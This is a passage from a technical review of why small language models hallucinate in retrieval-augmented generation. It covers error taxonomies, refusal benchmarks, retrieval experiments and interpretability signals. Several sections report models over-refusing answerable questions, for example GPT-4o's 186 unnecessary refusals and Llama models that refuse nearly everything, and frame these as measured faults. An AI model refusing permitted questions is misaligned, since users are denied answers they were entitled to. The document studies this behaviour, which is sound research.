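Generalisations and inferences, which together make up 56 percent of the new spans, are mostly unsupported additions. Numeric and logical inconsistencies are closer to contradictions. The patterns do not match these two kinds of error exactly. For example, "John Doe" contradicts the source regardless of why the model wrote it.

A quarter is far more than the 7.5 percent of text that the original annotators marked as contradictory in answers. The gap may mean that annotators overlook wrong figures that resemble the right ones. It may also arise because Yu and colleagues used a different measure, the number of spans, and included business descriptions, which contain many attributes that a model can misread. Their percentages also cover only the added spans, not all the errors in RAGTruth.

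The new labels also have weaknesses. The two reviewers co-wrote a paper that used the labels to evaluate its own detector. A language model chose which responses they reviewed, except for a random sample of 70 from the 1,129 it did not flag. They found more than 98 percent of that sample correct, or at most one mistake. This is reassuring, but a sample of 70 could still miss an error rate of several percent.

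Yu and colleagues cite an earlier project, RAGTruth++, in which even stricter annotation raised the number of hallucinated spans found in 408 answers and summaries from 86 to 865. Annotators who look for small overstatements can evidently keep finding more. The RAGTruth rates for Llama-2-7B-chat and Mistral are therefore probably too low by a strict standard, and some of the "false alarms" counted against detectors may have been real errors.

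Contradictions remained hard to detect even with better labels. Yu and colleagues' detector splits a response into claims and compares each claim with overlapping sections of the source, then with the whole source. It flagged 92 percent of the hallucinated responses but found a contradiction in only 40.9 percent of the responses that had one. GPT-4o mini, the model used in the detector, found a contradiction in 27.5 percent of them when given a single prompt instead.

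### A deployed financial chatbot

Researchers chose RAGTruth's questions and documents, so its mix of errors may not match what customers see. Cho and colleagues report an internal field test of a Korean financial service that used RAG. Human assessors read 2,265 responses and flagged 960 as errors, a broad category that included outdated documents and answers that needed trimming. Financial experts then inspected 434 of the flagged responses and confirmed 224 hallucinations.

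| Type | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 82 | 36.6% |
| Answer given when the documents held none | 65 | 29.0% |
| Contradiction | 45 | 20.1% |
| Answer that missed the point of the question | 21 | 9.4% |
| Refusal when the documents held the answer | 11 | 4.9% |

Of the 82 unsupported additions, 73 were fabricated details and nine were subjective opinions. Of the 45 contradictions, 22 involved wrong numbers and 11 involved a misunderstood financial term. Another 11 were inconsistencies, which Cho and colleagues define as conflicts with earlier turns of the conversation. RAGTruth has no equivalent category because its questions have no earlier turns.

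RAGTruth has no separate type for the 65 answers given without support. Counting them as unsupported additions gives 147 additions (77 percent) and 45 contradictions (23 percent). Additions are again more common, but contradictions are common enough to need attention, especially in a bank, where a wrong interest rate can cost a customer money.

Cho and colleagues estimate that 21.9 percent of all responses were hallucinated. They assume that hallucinations were as common in the 526 flagged responses they did not inspect as in the 434 they did, and that the assessors missed none in the 1,305 responses that passed. The researchers do not name the model or state its size in their account of the field test, so the results cannot be attributed to a small model. They also caution that the mix of errors may change with the service's settings.

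### When only wrong answers count

Contradictions can look more common than additions if researchers start from wrong answers instead of hallucinated text. Leung and colleagues compared each answer with a reference answer and kept only the incorrect ones. Among the 272 errors that their classifier attributed to the language model, 178 (65 percent) were misinterpretations of the documents, 34 (13 percent) were fabricated content, and six were cases where the model should have declined to answer.

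The classifier often got the specific type wrong, so these proportions are rough. The selection of answers probably matters too. As with exact match, a right answer with an invented detail may pass the comparison, so the detail isn't counted, while a misread fact makes the answer wrong. Additions can therefore make up most of the unfaithful text while misreadings cause most of the wrong answers, so the two results are compatible. For a developer who wants fewer wrong answers, contradictions matter more than their share of RAGTruth's characters suggests.

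### Whether small models make different errors

These studies don't settle whether small models make different kinds of error or just more errors. Niu and colleagues did not publish a breakdown of the four types by model. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* reports response counts for each of three models, and the mix is similar in all three, with 71, 72 and 77 responses containing a contradiction for every 100 containing an addition. Three models are too few to show whether the mix changes with model size.

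Niu and colleagues published their additional labels by model. In question answering, annotators thought that 25 percent of the hallucinated spans from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 might be true, compared with 33 percent for the 13-billion version and 32 percent for the 70-billion version. The smallest model's additions may therefore be false somewhat more often, perhaps because it encodes fewer facts. But the share that might be true did not rise beyond 13 billion parameters.

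The types of error differ most clearly in descriptions of businesses, where 209 of GPT-4's 354 hallucinated spans (59 percent) came from treating a missing value as "no". The share was 13 percent for Llama-2-7B-chat and 20 percent for Mistral-7B-Instruct. It stayed between 13 and 16 percent across all three Llama 2 sizes, so GPT-4's high share looks more like a trait of that model than an effect of size.

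Large models also differ from one another. Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash answer the same 404 questions, with GPT-5-mini as the judge. GPT-4o made 214 errors, of which 186 were unnecessary refusals. Gemini made 68, of which three were unnecessary refusals and 44 were answers that the documents did not support. Two large models can make very different kinds of errors on the same documents, so comparing one small model with one large model would reveal little about the effect of size.

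RAGTruth labels each response with its model and each hallucinated span with its type, so its annotations would allow a fuller comparison within the Llama 2 family. They would be less useful for comparing small models with GPT-4, which produced only 51 hallucinated spans in question answering. If four of those were contradictions, the long-run share of contradictions among GPT-4's hallucinated spans could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 19 percent.

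The difference in number is much clearer. Llama-2-7B-chat produced 1,010 hallucinated spans on the same questions. Even if only 7.5 percent of them were contradictions, that would be about 76, more than GPT-4's total for all types of hallucination.

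## What do small models do when the documents do not contain the answer?

A model told to answer only from its documents should decline when they do not contain the answer. Small models do this unreliably, sometimes answering without support and sometimes refusing questions that the documents do answer. In one set of tests, a model with 1.5 billion parameters answered nearly every question whether or not the documents supported an answer, while one with 8 billion refused nearly every question.

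### When documents are sufficient

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call retrieved text sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. A developer can apply this test while a system is running because it requires only the question and the text, not a known right answer. Sufficient text can therefore be wrong. The library passage gives an outdated closing time of 5 p.m., but it is still sufficient for a question about closing time, and nothing in it gives a model a reason to refuse.

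Text that points to two answers is insufficient unless it also shows which one applies. Joren and colleagues give the example of a question about which country Ali lives in. "Ali lives in Paris" does not answer this, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, the answer is almost certainly France. By the same rule, if one passage gives the library's closing time as 5 p.m. and another gives 6 p.m., a model should not pick one unless a passage shows which hours are current.

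Researchers disagree about how to treat passages that contain only part of the answer. Suppose a visitor asks when the library opens and whether it has a café, and the passage gives only the opening time. Joren and colleagues count incomplete information as insufficient. Song and colleagues consider one supported claim enough, and they score the answer only on the supported claims. The most useful reply gives the opening time and adds that the passage does not mention a café. This reply would earn full marks for correctness under Song and colleagues' scoring, but it would count as an error in a test where only a refusal counts as correct.

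### Four outcomes and two rates

Crossing the state of the documents with the model's decision gives four outcomes.

| | The model answers | The model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient documents | Correct answer, if it is faithful | Over-refusal |
| Insufficient documents | Over-answering | Correct refusal |

A model that refuses everything has a hallucination rate of zero, so the rate has to be read beside the answer rate.

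Suppose four models each receive the same 100 questions, and the documents contain enough information to answer 60 of them. Assume any answer to the other 40 is a hallucination.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 52 | 49 | 18 | 0 |
| Hallucinated answers, sufficient documents | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Over-refusals | 2 | 6 | 40 | 60 |
| Over-answers | 30 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
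| Correct refusals | 10 | 32 | 38 | 40 |
| Answer rate | 88% | 62% | 22% | 0% |
| Hallucinations, share of all questions | 36% | 13% | 4% | 0% |
| Hallucinations, share of answers given | 41% | 21% | 18% | None given |

Model D has the lowest hallucination rate but is useless. Model C has a lower rate than model B by either measure, but it refuses two-thirds of the questions it could have answered. Most developers would want model B, but they could not identify it from the hallucination rates alone. On HaluBench, Gemma 2 2B had the same fault as model C, refusing questions it could have answered.

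### Early evidence from the Sufficient Context study

Joren and colleagues tested models from 2024 on 452 questions from FreshQA, which covers facts that change over time, and 500 each from HotpotQA and Musique. Musique questions require a model to combine two to four facts. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged whether the text was sufficient to answer each question. It had matched human labels on this task in 93 percent of 115 deliberately difficult cases. A language model then sorted the responses into correct answers, abstentions and hallucinations. Any answer that disagreed with the reference counted as a hallucination, so a faithful answer from an outdated page could count as one.

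Joren and colleagues split results by whether the retrieved text was sufficient to answer the question. The smallest model they did this for was Gemma 2 27B, which is more than three times the size of the largest small model considered here. On the 115 human-labelled cases, it gave a correct answer 71 percent of the time when the text was sufficient, a wrong answer 25 percent of the time, and abstained 3 percent of the time. When the text was insufficient, it abstained 56 percent of the time and gave a wrong answer 35 percent of the time. Larger models answered correctly more often when the text was sufficient (78 to 86 percent), but did not consistently abstain more. With insufficient text, GPT-4o gave a wrong answer 15 percent of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 40 percent. Only about 50 cases had insufficient text, so a single case changes the percentages for that group by about two points.

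Joren and colleagues also tested one model under 8 billion parameters, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, but did not split its results by whether the retrieved text was sufficient to answer the question. On Musique, it answered 28.8 percent of questions correctly and 59.4 percent incorrectly, and abstained on 11.8 percent. Gemini had classified the text as insufficient for 55.4 percent of the Musique questions. If that share holds for the questions Mistral received, it must have answered at least 79 percent of those with insufficient text, even if all its abstentions were on those questions.

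Giving a model documents can make it less likely to abstain. Mistral abstained on 29.8 percent of the Musique questions without any retrieved text, and less often with it. Joren and colleagues saw the same fall in larger models and suggest that any context, useful or not, may raise a model's confidence. But on HotpotQA, Mistral's abstention rate rose slightly when it received documents, from 7.6 to 9.2 percent.

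An over-answer can also be right. The leading models in the study correctly answered 35 to 62 percent of questions with insufficient text. Joren and colleagues think most of these answers came from the models' training. Others were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions, or cases where the text supplied one fact the model lacked and training supplied the rest. The study counts all of these answers as correct, but under the strict rule they are still unsupported.

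### How Song and colleagues score refusals

Song and colleagues built a measure called Trust-Score, which averages three scores for deciding when to refuse, covering the expected claims and providing citations. To decide whether a question is answerable, they search the documents for the text of an expected answer, then use an entailment model to confirm that the passage supports it. The second step rules out accidental matches. For example, one question asks how many state parks Virginia has, and the expected answer is 38. A retrieved document contains the number 38, but only as the miles of the Appalachian Trail in the area, so the question counts as unanswerable.

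The refusal part, called the grounded-refusal score, averages two F1 scores, one for the decision to answer and one for the decision to refuse. In counts:

F1 for answers = 2 × (answerable questions answered) / (all questions answered + all answerable questions)

F1 for refusals = 2 × (unanswerable questions refused) / (all questions refused + all unanswerable questions)

grounded-refusal score = (F1 for answers + F1 for refusals) / 2

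The score measures only whether a model makes the right choice to answer or decline, not the quality of its answers. In the example with 100 questions, model A would score 58, model B 85, model C 57 and model D 29, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Models A and C have nearly equal scores but opposite faults, so the score needs to be reported with an answer rate.

### Untrained small models

Song and colleagues tested small chat models before training them on when to refuse. Each prompt contained two worked examples, then the question and the five top-ranked documents. On ASQA, a set of factual questions that call for long answers, the documents supported an answer to 610 of 948 questions, or 64 percent.

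The published answer rate and grounded-refusal score together determine how many questions of each kind a model answered. Solving the equations above for those numbers gives the third and fourth columns of the table.

| Model | All questions answered | Answerable questions answered | Unanswerable questions answered | Grounded-refusal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 29.9% | 32% | 25% | 47.2 |
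| Llama-3.2-1B | 60.2% | 61% | 59% | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98.5% | 99% | 97% | 41.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.3% | 2% | 1% | 28.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.4% | 34% | 16% | 51.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 63.2% | 65% | 61% | 52.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.1% | 97% | 83% | 54.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.5% | 2% | Under 1% | 28.6 |

Llama-3.2-1B answered 61 percent of the answerable questions and 59 percent of the unanswerable ones, so whether the documents contained the answer had almost no effect on whether it responded. This doesn't show in its overall answer rate of 60.2 percent, which is close to the ideal of 64 percent, the share of questions that were answerable. A program that ignored the documents and answered a random 64 percent of the questions would score about 50, nearly the same as Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini.

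Qwen2.5-3B was better at distinguishing answerable questions from unanswerable ones. It answered the answerable questions about twice as often as the unanswerable ones, but it refused two-thirds of the answerable ones. Qwen2.5-7B had the highest score even though it answered 83 percent of the unanswerable questions. Answer rates did not rise or fall steadily with model size in either the Llama or the Qwen family.

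The share of questions a model answered also changed from one question set to another, often in the wrong direction. On ELI5, which asks for explanations, the documents supported an answer to only 207 of 1,000 questions, but Llama-3.2-1B answered 88.4 percent of the questions, compared with 60.2 percent on ASQA, and Qwen2.5-3B answered 68.8 percent, compared with 27.4 percent.

Llama-3-8B's near-total refusals were probably due more to the prompt than to the model's capacity. Song and colleagues found that prompts meant to keep models to the documents could make them refuse or answer too often. Mala and colleagues used a different prompt, and in their tests Llama 3.1 8B, a later version, refused a far smaller share of questions. Developers should therefore measure over-answering and over-refusal again after every change to the prompt.

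Averages that include a citation score can hide near-total refusal. Llama-3-8B had the highest citation score of any untrained small model on ASQA, 86.5, but the score covers only answered questions, and the model answered just 14. Its overall Trust-Score was 39.4, compared with 32.3 for Llama-3.2-1B, which answered 571 questions.

Grounded-refusal scores cannot be compared across datasets because they depend on how many questions are answerable. A model that refuses every question scores 26.3 on ASQA and 44.2 on ELI5, while one that answers every question scores 39.2 and 17.2. Llama-3-8B refused all 1,000 ELI5 questions and so scored 44.2, higher than the 37.1 for Qwen2.5-7B, which answered 83 percent of them.

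### Partial, ambiguous and conflicting documents

Documents can have defects other than a missing answer. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tests six kinds of defect.

| Defect | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing information | The question asks for a chief executive's name, which the passage leaves out. |
| Contradiction | The passage gives a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million. |
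| Ambiguity | "Bat" could mean the animal or the sports equipment. |
| False premise | The question asks about a company's "Mars division", which does not exist. |
| Wrong level of detail | The question asks for a city's average income, but the passage gives two people's salaries. |
| Request for an opinion | The question asks which painting is more beautiful, but the passage gives only their dimensions. |

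Muhamed and colleagues started with 100 questions and Wikipedia passages that answered them, and had four language models edit the questions or passages to introduce these defects. Each defect comes in three strengths. The mildest leaves the question answerable, to test for unnecessary refusals, and the other two require a refusal. The researchers kept an edit only if all four models approved it, which produced 1,600 test cases. An expert checked 180 of the edits and accepted 93.1 percent. A second benchmark has 1,506 cases, with ten passages per question.

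The tested model must either answer or return a code for the defect that makes the question unanswerable. The main measure, refusal accuracy, is the share of unanswerable questions for which the model refused and gave the right code. A low score can mean that the model answered these questions or that it refused but gave the wrong code. GPT-4o answered only 4.3 percent of the unanswerable questions in the single-passage test, but it identified the right defect in only 54.1 percent of its refusals.

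Small models did badly on this measure. OLMo-2, a family of open models, scored 5.1 percent at 1 billion parameters and 19.3 percent at 32 billion. Llama 3.1 was about three times as accurate at 70 billion parameters as at 8 billion, so the smaller model scored no more than about 32 percent. Every version of Qwen1.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, scored below 17 percent.

A model can become much better at answering questions and still be poor at refusing when the documents lack the answer. Qwen1.5's accuracy on answerable questions rose from 13.0 percent at 4 billion parameters to 56.1 percent at 7 billion, but its refusal accuracy remained low. Preference training raised refusal accuracy in OLMo-2, so size is not the only factor.

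These results probably understate how often small models detect a problem. The models had to return one of six exact codes, so a small model may have detected the problem but failed to follow the instructions. Muhamed and colleagues also chose the original questions because several large models could answer them, but did not check whether small models could. Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and newer small models may do better.

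In the single-passage test, larger models from 2024 and 2025 handled missing information correctly 76 to 98 percent of the time, but the best of them reached only 31.1 percent when the passage had the wrong level of detail. When they refused for the wrong reason, the reason they gave was most often missing information. A test that only removes the answer from the passage therefore measures the easiest kind of refusal.

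Models that correctly refused more unanswerable questions also tended to refuse more answerable ones. GPT-4o refused 62.8 percent of the mildly edited questions it should have answered. OpenAI's o4-mini refused only 17.8 percent of those but answered 21.5 percent of the unanswerable ones. Adding passages made the task harder. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest refusal accuracy with one passage, at 73.0 percent, but reached only 36.1 percent with ten. A typical RAG system supplies several passages, so the lower figure is more relevant.

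RefusalBench does not include outdated documents as a separate defect. Attaching a date to each passage would at least show which of two conflicting passages is newer.

### Near misses from the search step

In practice, documents that don't contain the answer are often still on the right subject. *Evaluating Small Language Models as Summarizers for Local RAG System*, from Aizip, a company that builds small models, simulates this by discarding the three best search results for some questions and giving the model those ranked fourth to tenth. It tested 11 open models of about 1 to 4 billion parameters on 1,000 questions, many about manuals and policy documents. All 11 scored lower on refusing than on answering. BitNet, with 2.4 billion parameters, was among the best at answering but did poorly when it should have refused.

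The comparison is weaker than it sounds. Only about 100 of the questions were unanswerable, and the refusal scores measured how well the model explained what was missing and whether it asked a helpful clarifying question. A model that just said "I don't know" could therefore lose marks even though it hadn't tried to answer. Aizip also had a commercial interest in the finding, since it announced its own model to address the weaknesses it reported.

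Aizip's LLM judge first decided whether the documents were sufficient to answer the question, without seeing the model's response. When Aizip showed it the response at that stage, the judge's accuracy fell from 98 to as low as 60 percent, even with instructions to ignore the response. A judge that assesses the documents and the response together may therefore accept a plausible-sounding answer even when the documents are insufficient.

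### Moving the decision out of the model

A developer can also let a separate component decide whether to show an answer. Joren and colleagues combined a rating of whether the text was sufficient with the answering model's confidence in its own answer. For open models, they measured confidence by sampling 20 answers to each question and repeatedly asking the model whether those answers were right. A simple statistical model used the rating and the confidence to estimate the risk of hallucination, and the system withheld any answer whose estimated risk exceeded a chosen limit.

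Combining confidence with a sufficiency check, rather than using confidence alone, raised Gemma 2 27B's accuracy on HotpotQA by more than 10 percent when the system answered only the questions it rated safest. It gave no benefit on Musique, where the model was usually wrong. Blocking every question with insufficient text would have discarded the answers that models got right from memory, so Joren and colleagues did not do this. A developer who applies the strict rule does not want those answers, so a sufficiency check alone may be enough.

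The obstacle for a small system is the size of the model that checks whether the retrieved text is sufficient. Joren and colleagues used two language models as checkers, and the one that needs less compute, FLAMe, has 24 billion parameters. Judging by its published scores on their human-labelled cases, it would have blocked about four in five questions with insufficient text and wrongly blocked about one in sixteen with sufficient text. They tested no checker small enough to run beside a small model on a laptop.

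## Why do small models fail to use the text they are given?

A small model can have the answer in its prompt and still get the question wrong. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) reports the worst result. On questions that a 7-billion-parameter model could not answer from memory, adding a passage that contained the expected answer raised its score only to 14.6 percent. Models with 1 billion parameters scored 70 percent or more when other researchers gave them the article each question came from. Much of the gap probably comes from Pandey's passages, many of which may have contained the right words without answering the question.

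### Pandey's experiment

Pandey took 500 questions from Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions, and 500 from HotpotQA. The study tested four models in 4-bit form: SmolLM2 with 360 million parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. A smaller test of Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits served as a cross-check.

Pandey first had each model answer without documents, and called a question "known" to the model if its answer exactly matched the reference and "unknown" otherwise. Known questions made up 18.5 percent of the total for the 7B model and 9 percent for the 1.5B model. The models then answered again with passages from an ordinary embedding search, and a third time with a passage containing the reference answer placed first. Such a passage existed for 756 of the 1,000 questions, and the main results cover only those.

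| Questions | Passages | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Ordinary search | 4.6% | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| Unknown | Matching passage first | 10.0% | 12.8% | 14.6% |
| Known | Ordinary search | 36.0% | 46.4% | 48.8% |
| Known | Matching passage first | 43.0% | 54.4% | 58.4% |

By definition, every model scores 0 on its unknown questions and 100 on its known ones without passages. When given the matching passage, the 7B model correctly answered about one in seven of its unknown questions, but got 42 percent of its known questions wrong. The 360-million-parameter model scored zero whenever it received passages, though it had known only 11 of the questions without them.

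Pandey used automatic rules to sort the 2,588 wrong answers that the four models gave when they had a matching passage, and agreed with the rules on 89 percent of a sample of 96. The largest class was "irrelevant generation", or text with no meaningful overlap with the passage. It made up all the failures of the smallest model, and 64 percent at 1.5B, 73 percent at 3B and 61 percent at 7B. For example, when asked which country the Jutland Peninsula is in, the 3B model replied that the peninsula is a large body of water. Refusals made up 20 percent of failures at 1.5B, 7 percent at 3B and 24 percent at 7B. Most of the other wrong answers named the wrong person or thing from the passage, or gave the right answer in more words than the reference.

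### Gains against losses

Whether retrieval helps overall depends on how many answers the model already knows:

net change = share unknown × gain on unknown questions − share known × loss on known questions

For the 7B model with ordinary search, this gives 0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 ≈ 6.5 − 9.5, a loss of 3 percentage points. With the matching passage, the result is 0.815 × 14.6 − 0.185 × 41.6 ≈ 11.9 − 7.7, a gain of 4.2 points.

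However, the calculation takes the shares from all 1,000 questions but the gains and losses from only the 756 with a matching passage. Pandey's percentages and the total of 2,588 failures imply that the 7B model knew the answers to 166 of the 756, or 22 percent. It answered 128 of them correctly with ordinary search, a net loss of 5.0 percentage points, and 183 with the matching passage, a net gain of 2.2 points.

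Even on these figures, retrieval is worthwhile for many systems. With ordinary search, it gives the 7B model more correct answers than it takes away when the model can answer fewer than about 13.5 percent of the questions without it. Pandey's questions concern facts from Wikipedia, which is common in training data. Without retrieval, a model will be able to answer almost none of the questions about a company's internal manuals, so retrieval can make very few correct answers wrong.

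### Did the passages answer the questions?

Pandey's document store held 500,000 passages of 100 words each, about 2 percent of English Wikipedia, from articles chosen almost at random. The article that answers a given question therefore had about a 2 percent chance of being included. Many facts appear in several articles, but that can hardly explain why 75.6 percent of the questions had a matching passage, especially since HotpotQA questions require facts from two documents.

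Accidental matches are a more likely explanation. Pandey required only that the passage contain the answer string, so a passage about Danish football could match the Jutland question because it includes the word "Denmark". Pandey acknowledges that some passages may mention the answer only incidentally. Song and colleagues used an entailment model to remove such matches.

The search results also suggest that such passages were common. Embedding search put a passage containing the answer in its top 20 for 38.2 percent of the Natural Questions items and 30.6 percent of the HotpotQA ones, or about 344 questions in all. (Pandey's overall figure of 22.9 percent appears to average in zeros from a third dataset that the main experiment left out.) So for more than half of the 756 questions, the top 20 included no passage containing the answer. The search will have missed some good passages, and some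 of its matches will have been accidental. But if only those 344 questions had a useful passage, and the model answered none of the others correctly, its score of 14.6 percent would correspond to about 32 percent on those 344.

A passage that does not answer the question also changes what counts as a failure. Pandey told the models in the standard prompt to answer from the context, so a refusal is correct when the passage lacks the answer. A wrong answer from memory would share few words with such a passage and could count as irrelevant generation, even though the passage contained no answer to use. But correct refusals cannot explain the whole result. The 7B model refused about 138 times, and excluding all those questions would raise its overall score with matching passages only from 24 to 30 percent.

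Pandey tested the quality of the passages by dropping the lowest-scoring 15 percent. No model's exact-match score changed by more than one point. If the dropped passages had all been useless, the 7B model's score should have risen from 14.6 percent to about 17 percent. Either few passages were useless, or the score used to rank them did not separate useful passages from accidental matches. If half of the passages were accidental matches, dropping 15 percent would leave most of those in place even with a perfect ranking.

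Exact-match scoring accounts for another part of the low figure, because it rejects correct answers that are worded differently from the reference. The 3B model's answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which was selected as the capital in 1908" counted as a failure. A looser rule raises the 7B model's score on unknown questions from 14.6 to about 21 percent. Pandey gives no looser score for the known questions, where the effect could be larger. A question counted as known only if the model's answer without a passage matched the reference exactly, so if the model gave the same answer in a full sentence after seeing a passage, the study counted that answer as lost.

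The 4-bit compression matters less. Llama 3.1 8B, run at 16 bits, also scored lower with embedding search than without documents (17.5 versus 24.0 percent on 200 questions). Ridder and Schilling found that compression barely changed Llama-2-7B-chat's hallucination rate. But Pandey did not give the 16-bit model matching passages, so its lower score may only reflect a poor search.

In Pandey's pilot test of 200 questions, embedding search found a passage containing the answer for about 70. The 3B model answered 37 percent of those questions correctly without documents but only 27 percent with them. The search had ranked these passages highly, so fewer are likely to be accidental matches, which makes poor passages a less likely explanation for the drop. Wordier answers could still explain some of it, and 70 questions is a small sample, but the result suggests that passages can reduce accuracy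 somewhat even when they contain the answer.

### Replications and contrary results

The clearest contrary evidence comes from questions whose source document is known. In *OKBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 write questions from news articles published in the previous 24 hours, then tested models with and without each question's source article. In the open-ended version, the correct answer is a phrase of up to ten tokens copied from the article.

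| Model | Without the article | With the article |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4.6% | 70.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.8% | 74.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.2% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.7% | 82.9% |

Li and colleagues used a language model to check whether the first line of each response equalled the reference phrase, ignoring capitals and punctuation. That is nearly as strict as exact match, so lenient scoring probably does not explain the difference from Pandey's results. But the task was easier. GPT-4.1 was given the article when it wrote each question, so the question probably shared some of the article's wording, and the news was too recent for the models to have memorized competing answers. These figures are therefore close to the best a small model can do. They still rule out Pandey's suggestion that scores above 50 percent may require more than 7 billion parameters, at least for simple questions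 about a single article.

Ordinary search can help small models too. In *Stable-RAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3-8B five Wikipedia passages for each Natural Questions item. Its accuracy rose from 25.2 percent without documents to 45.8 percent with them. Pandey's Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same accuracy without documents, 24.0 percent, but did worse with them. Zhang and colleagues counted any answer containing the reference string as correct, which favours long answers, and their search probably covered far more than 2 percent of Wikipedia. They found gains for Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B on three question sets with two search methods, although the gain on HotpotQA was sometimes only 4 points.

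*MAM-AI* (2026), a study of a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, partly supports Pandey. Retrieved guidelines did not improve answers on a health benchmark, and the loss grew from 0.01 at 4 billion parameters to 0.10 at 33 billion. The study's explanation is that a large model already knows the answer, so a retrieved passage adds little except distraction. This is possible under Pandey's formula because a model that knows more has more correct answers to lose. Pandey's own results on the trend are mixed. With ordinary search, the estimated net loss grew from 1.6 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 2.9 at 7 billion in the main experiment, but shrank from 11 points to 2.5 in the pilot.

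Whether a model keeps its correct answers when given added text seems to depend largon the quality of the passage. In *M4-RAG* (2025), a benchmark of multilingual questions about images, models kept 95 to 100 percent of their initially correct answers when the retrieved text was highly relevant. Pandey's 7B model kept 58 percent. The tasks differ, but the high retention in *M4-RAG* suggests that added text does not always do serious harm.

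### Memory against the passage

A common explanation for unfaithful answers is knowledge conflict, in which the passage contradicts the model's parametric knowledge, as with the library's two closing times. Conflict does not always cause an error, and some errors occur without it. Yu and colleagues identified prior knowledge as the cause of only about 8 percent of the spans they added to RAGTruth. Readers can recognise this cause only when the wording reveals it, so some researchers look for it inside the model.

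Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) did this in *ReDeEP* with Llama-2-7B-chat and its annotated RAGTruth answers. Each layer of such a model has two main parts. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, including the passages. A feed-forward network then adds information that seems to come largely from training. Sun and colleagues devised a score for each part.

The context score averages the model's internal representations of the 10 percent of passage tokens to which an attention head gives the most weight, then measures how similar that average is to the representation of the token being written. The knowledge score compares the model's next-token predictions just before and just after a feed-forward network. A large change means that the network contributed a lot.

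The context score was lower on average for hallucinated answers than for faithful ones in 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads. The knowledge score was higher for hallucinated answers, especially in the later layers. The heads most closely associated with hallucination tended to be those that copy information from earlier text. Further analysis suggested that these heads usually attended to the right part of the passage, but that the model lost the information before writing the answer.

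Sun and colleagues then added noise to the copying heads' attention and amplified the later feed-forward networks while the model processed faithful answers. Both changes made those answers less probable, and by more than the same changes did elsewhere in the model. This shows that faithful answers depend on these parts, but not that the parts cause most ordinary hallucinations, since damaging a useful part will spoil an answer even if that part isn't what usually fails. Strengthening the copying heads and weakening the feed-forward networks made Llama models' answers more truthful, which is better evidence that these parts cause hallucinations.

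Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025), in *LUMINA*, measured the same two influences without picking out particular heads or layers. To measure use of the documents, they replaced the retrieved passages with random ones and recorded how far the model's predictions for each token moved. If they barely moved, the passages had mattered little. To measure use of memory, they recorded how late in the sequence of layers the model settled on its final choice of token. For each token, the two measures combine as:

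hallucination score = 0.5 × use of memory − 0.5 × use of the documents

The answer's score is the average over all its tokens. Yeh and colleagues also checked that the measures behave as they should. For example, the document measure was higher and the memory measure was lower when the model had documents than when it had none. They ran these checks on more than 65,000 tokens, so even a small difference would have passed.

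The table shows how well the LUMINA score separates hallucinated answers from clean ones. Each figure is the probability that a hallucinated answer scores higher than a clean one, so 0.5 is chance. The entropy column uses only the model's uncertainty about each token and does not try to distinguish reliance on memory from reliance on the documents.

| Model | Dataset | LUMINA | ReDeEP | Entropy |
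|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | RAGTruth | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Mistral-7B | RAGTruth | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3-8B | RAGTruth | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Llama-2-13B | RAGTruth | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Llama-2-7B | HalluRAG | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-7B | HalluRAG | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Llama-2-13B | HalluRAG | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

Reliance on memory is associated with hallucination, but for the 7B and 8B models, uncertainty alone predicts hallucination almost as well in most rows. A model that finds a passage hard to interpret could be uncertain, settle late on each token and make mistakes, even with no contrary fact in its memory. The signals also fit unsupported additions at least as well as they fit conflicts with the passages, because a model can add a remembered detail that the passages never mention. Unsupported additions make up most of the hallucinated text in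 RAGTruth's answers.

Neither study explains why small models in particular should fail. The tests of whether the signals predict a model's own errors covered models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and did not show stronger signs of memory use in the smaller ones. *M4-RAG* suggests that reliance on memory instead grows with size, since its larger models were less likely to change an answer in response to retrieved text. Small models hold less knowledge that could compete with a passage, so their difficulty may lie more in reading it.

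### The order of the passages

The order of the retrieved passages can change a model's answer. Zhang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B five passages for each of 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, including one that contained the answer. They kept that passage in one position, rearranged the others, and measured how often a rearrangement led to a hallucinated answer. The rate was 50.8 percent with the answer passage first, 71.4 percent with it second, and between 82 and 86 percent with it third, fourth or fifth.

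These rates appear to include questions that the model would get wrong in any order, so they overstate the effect of order. The rise of more than 30 points between first place and third is better evidence of that effect. Random shuffling does much less damage than a search for harmful orders. It lowered the accuracy of a fine-tuned version of the same model from 42.1 to 36.4 percent on Natural Questions and from 55.5 to 53.2 percent on TriviaQA.

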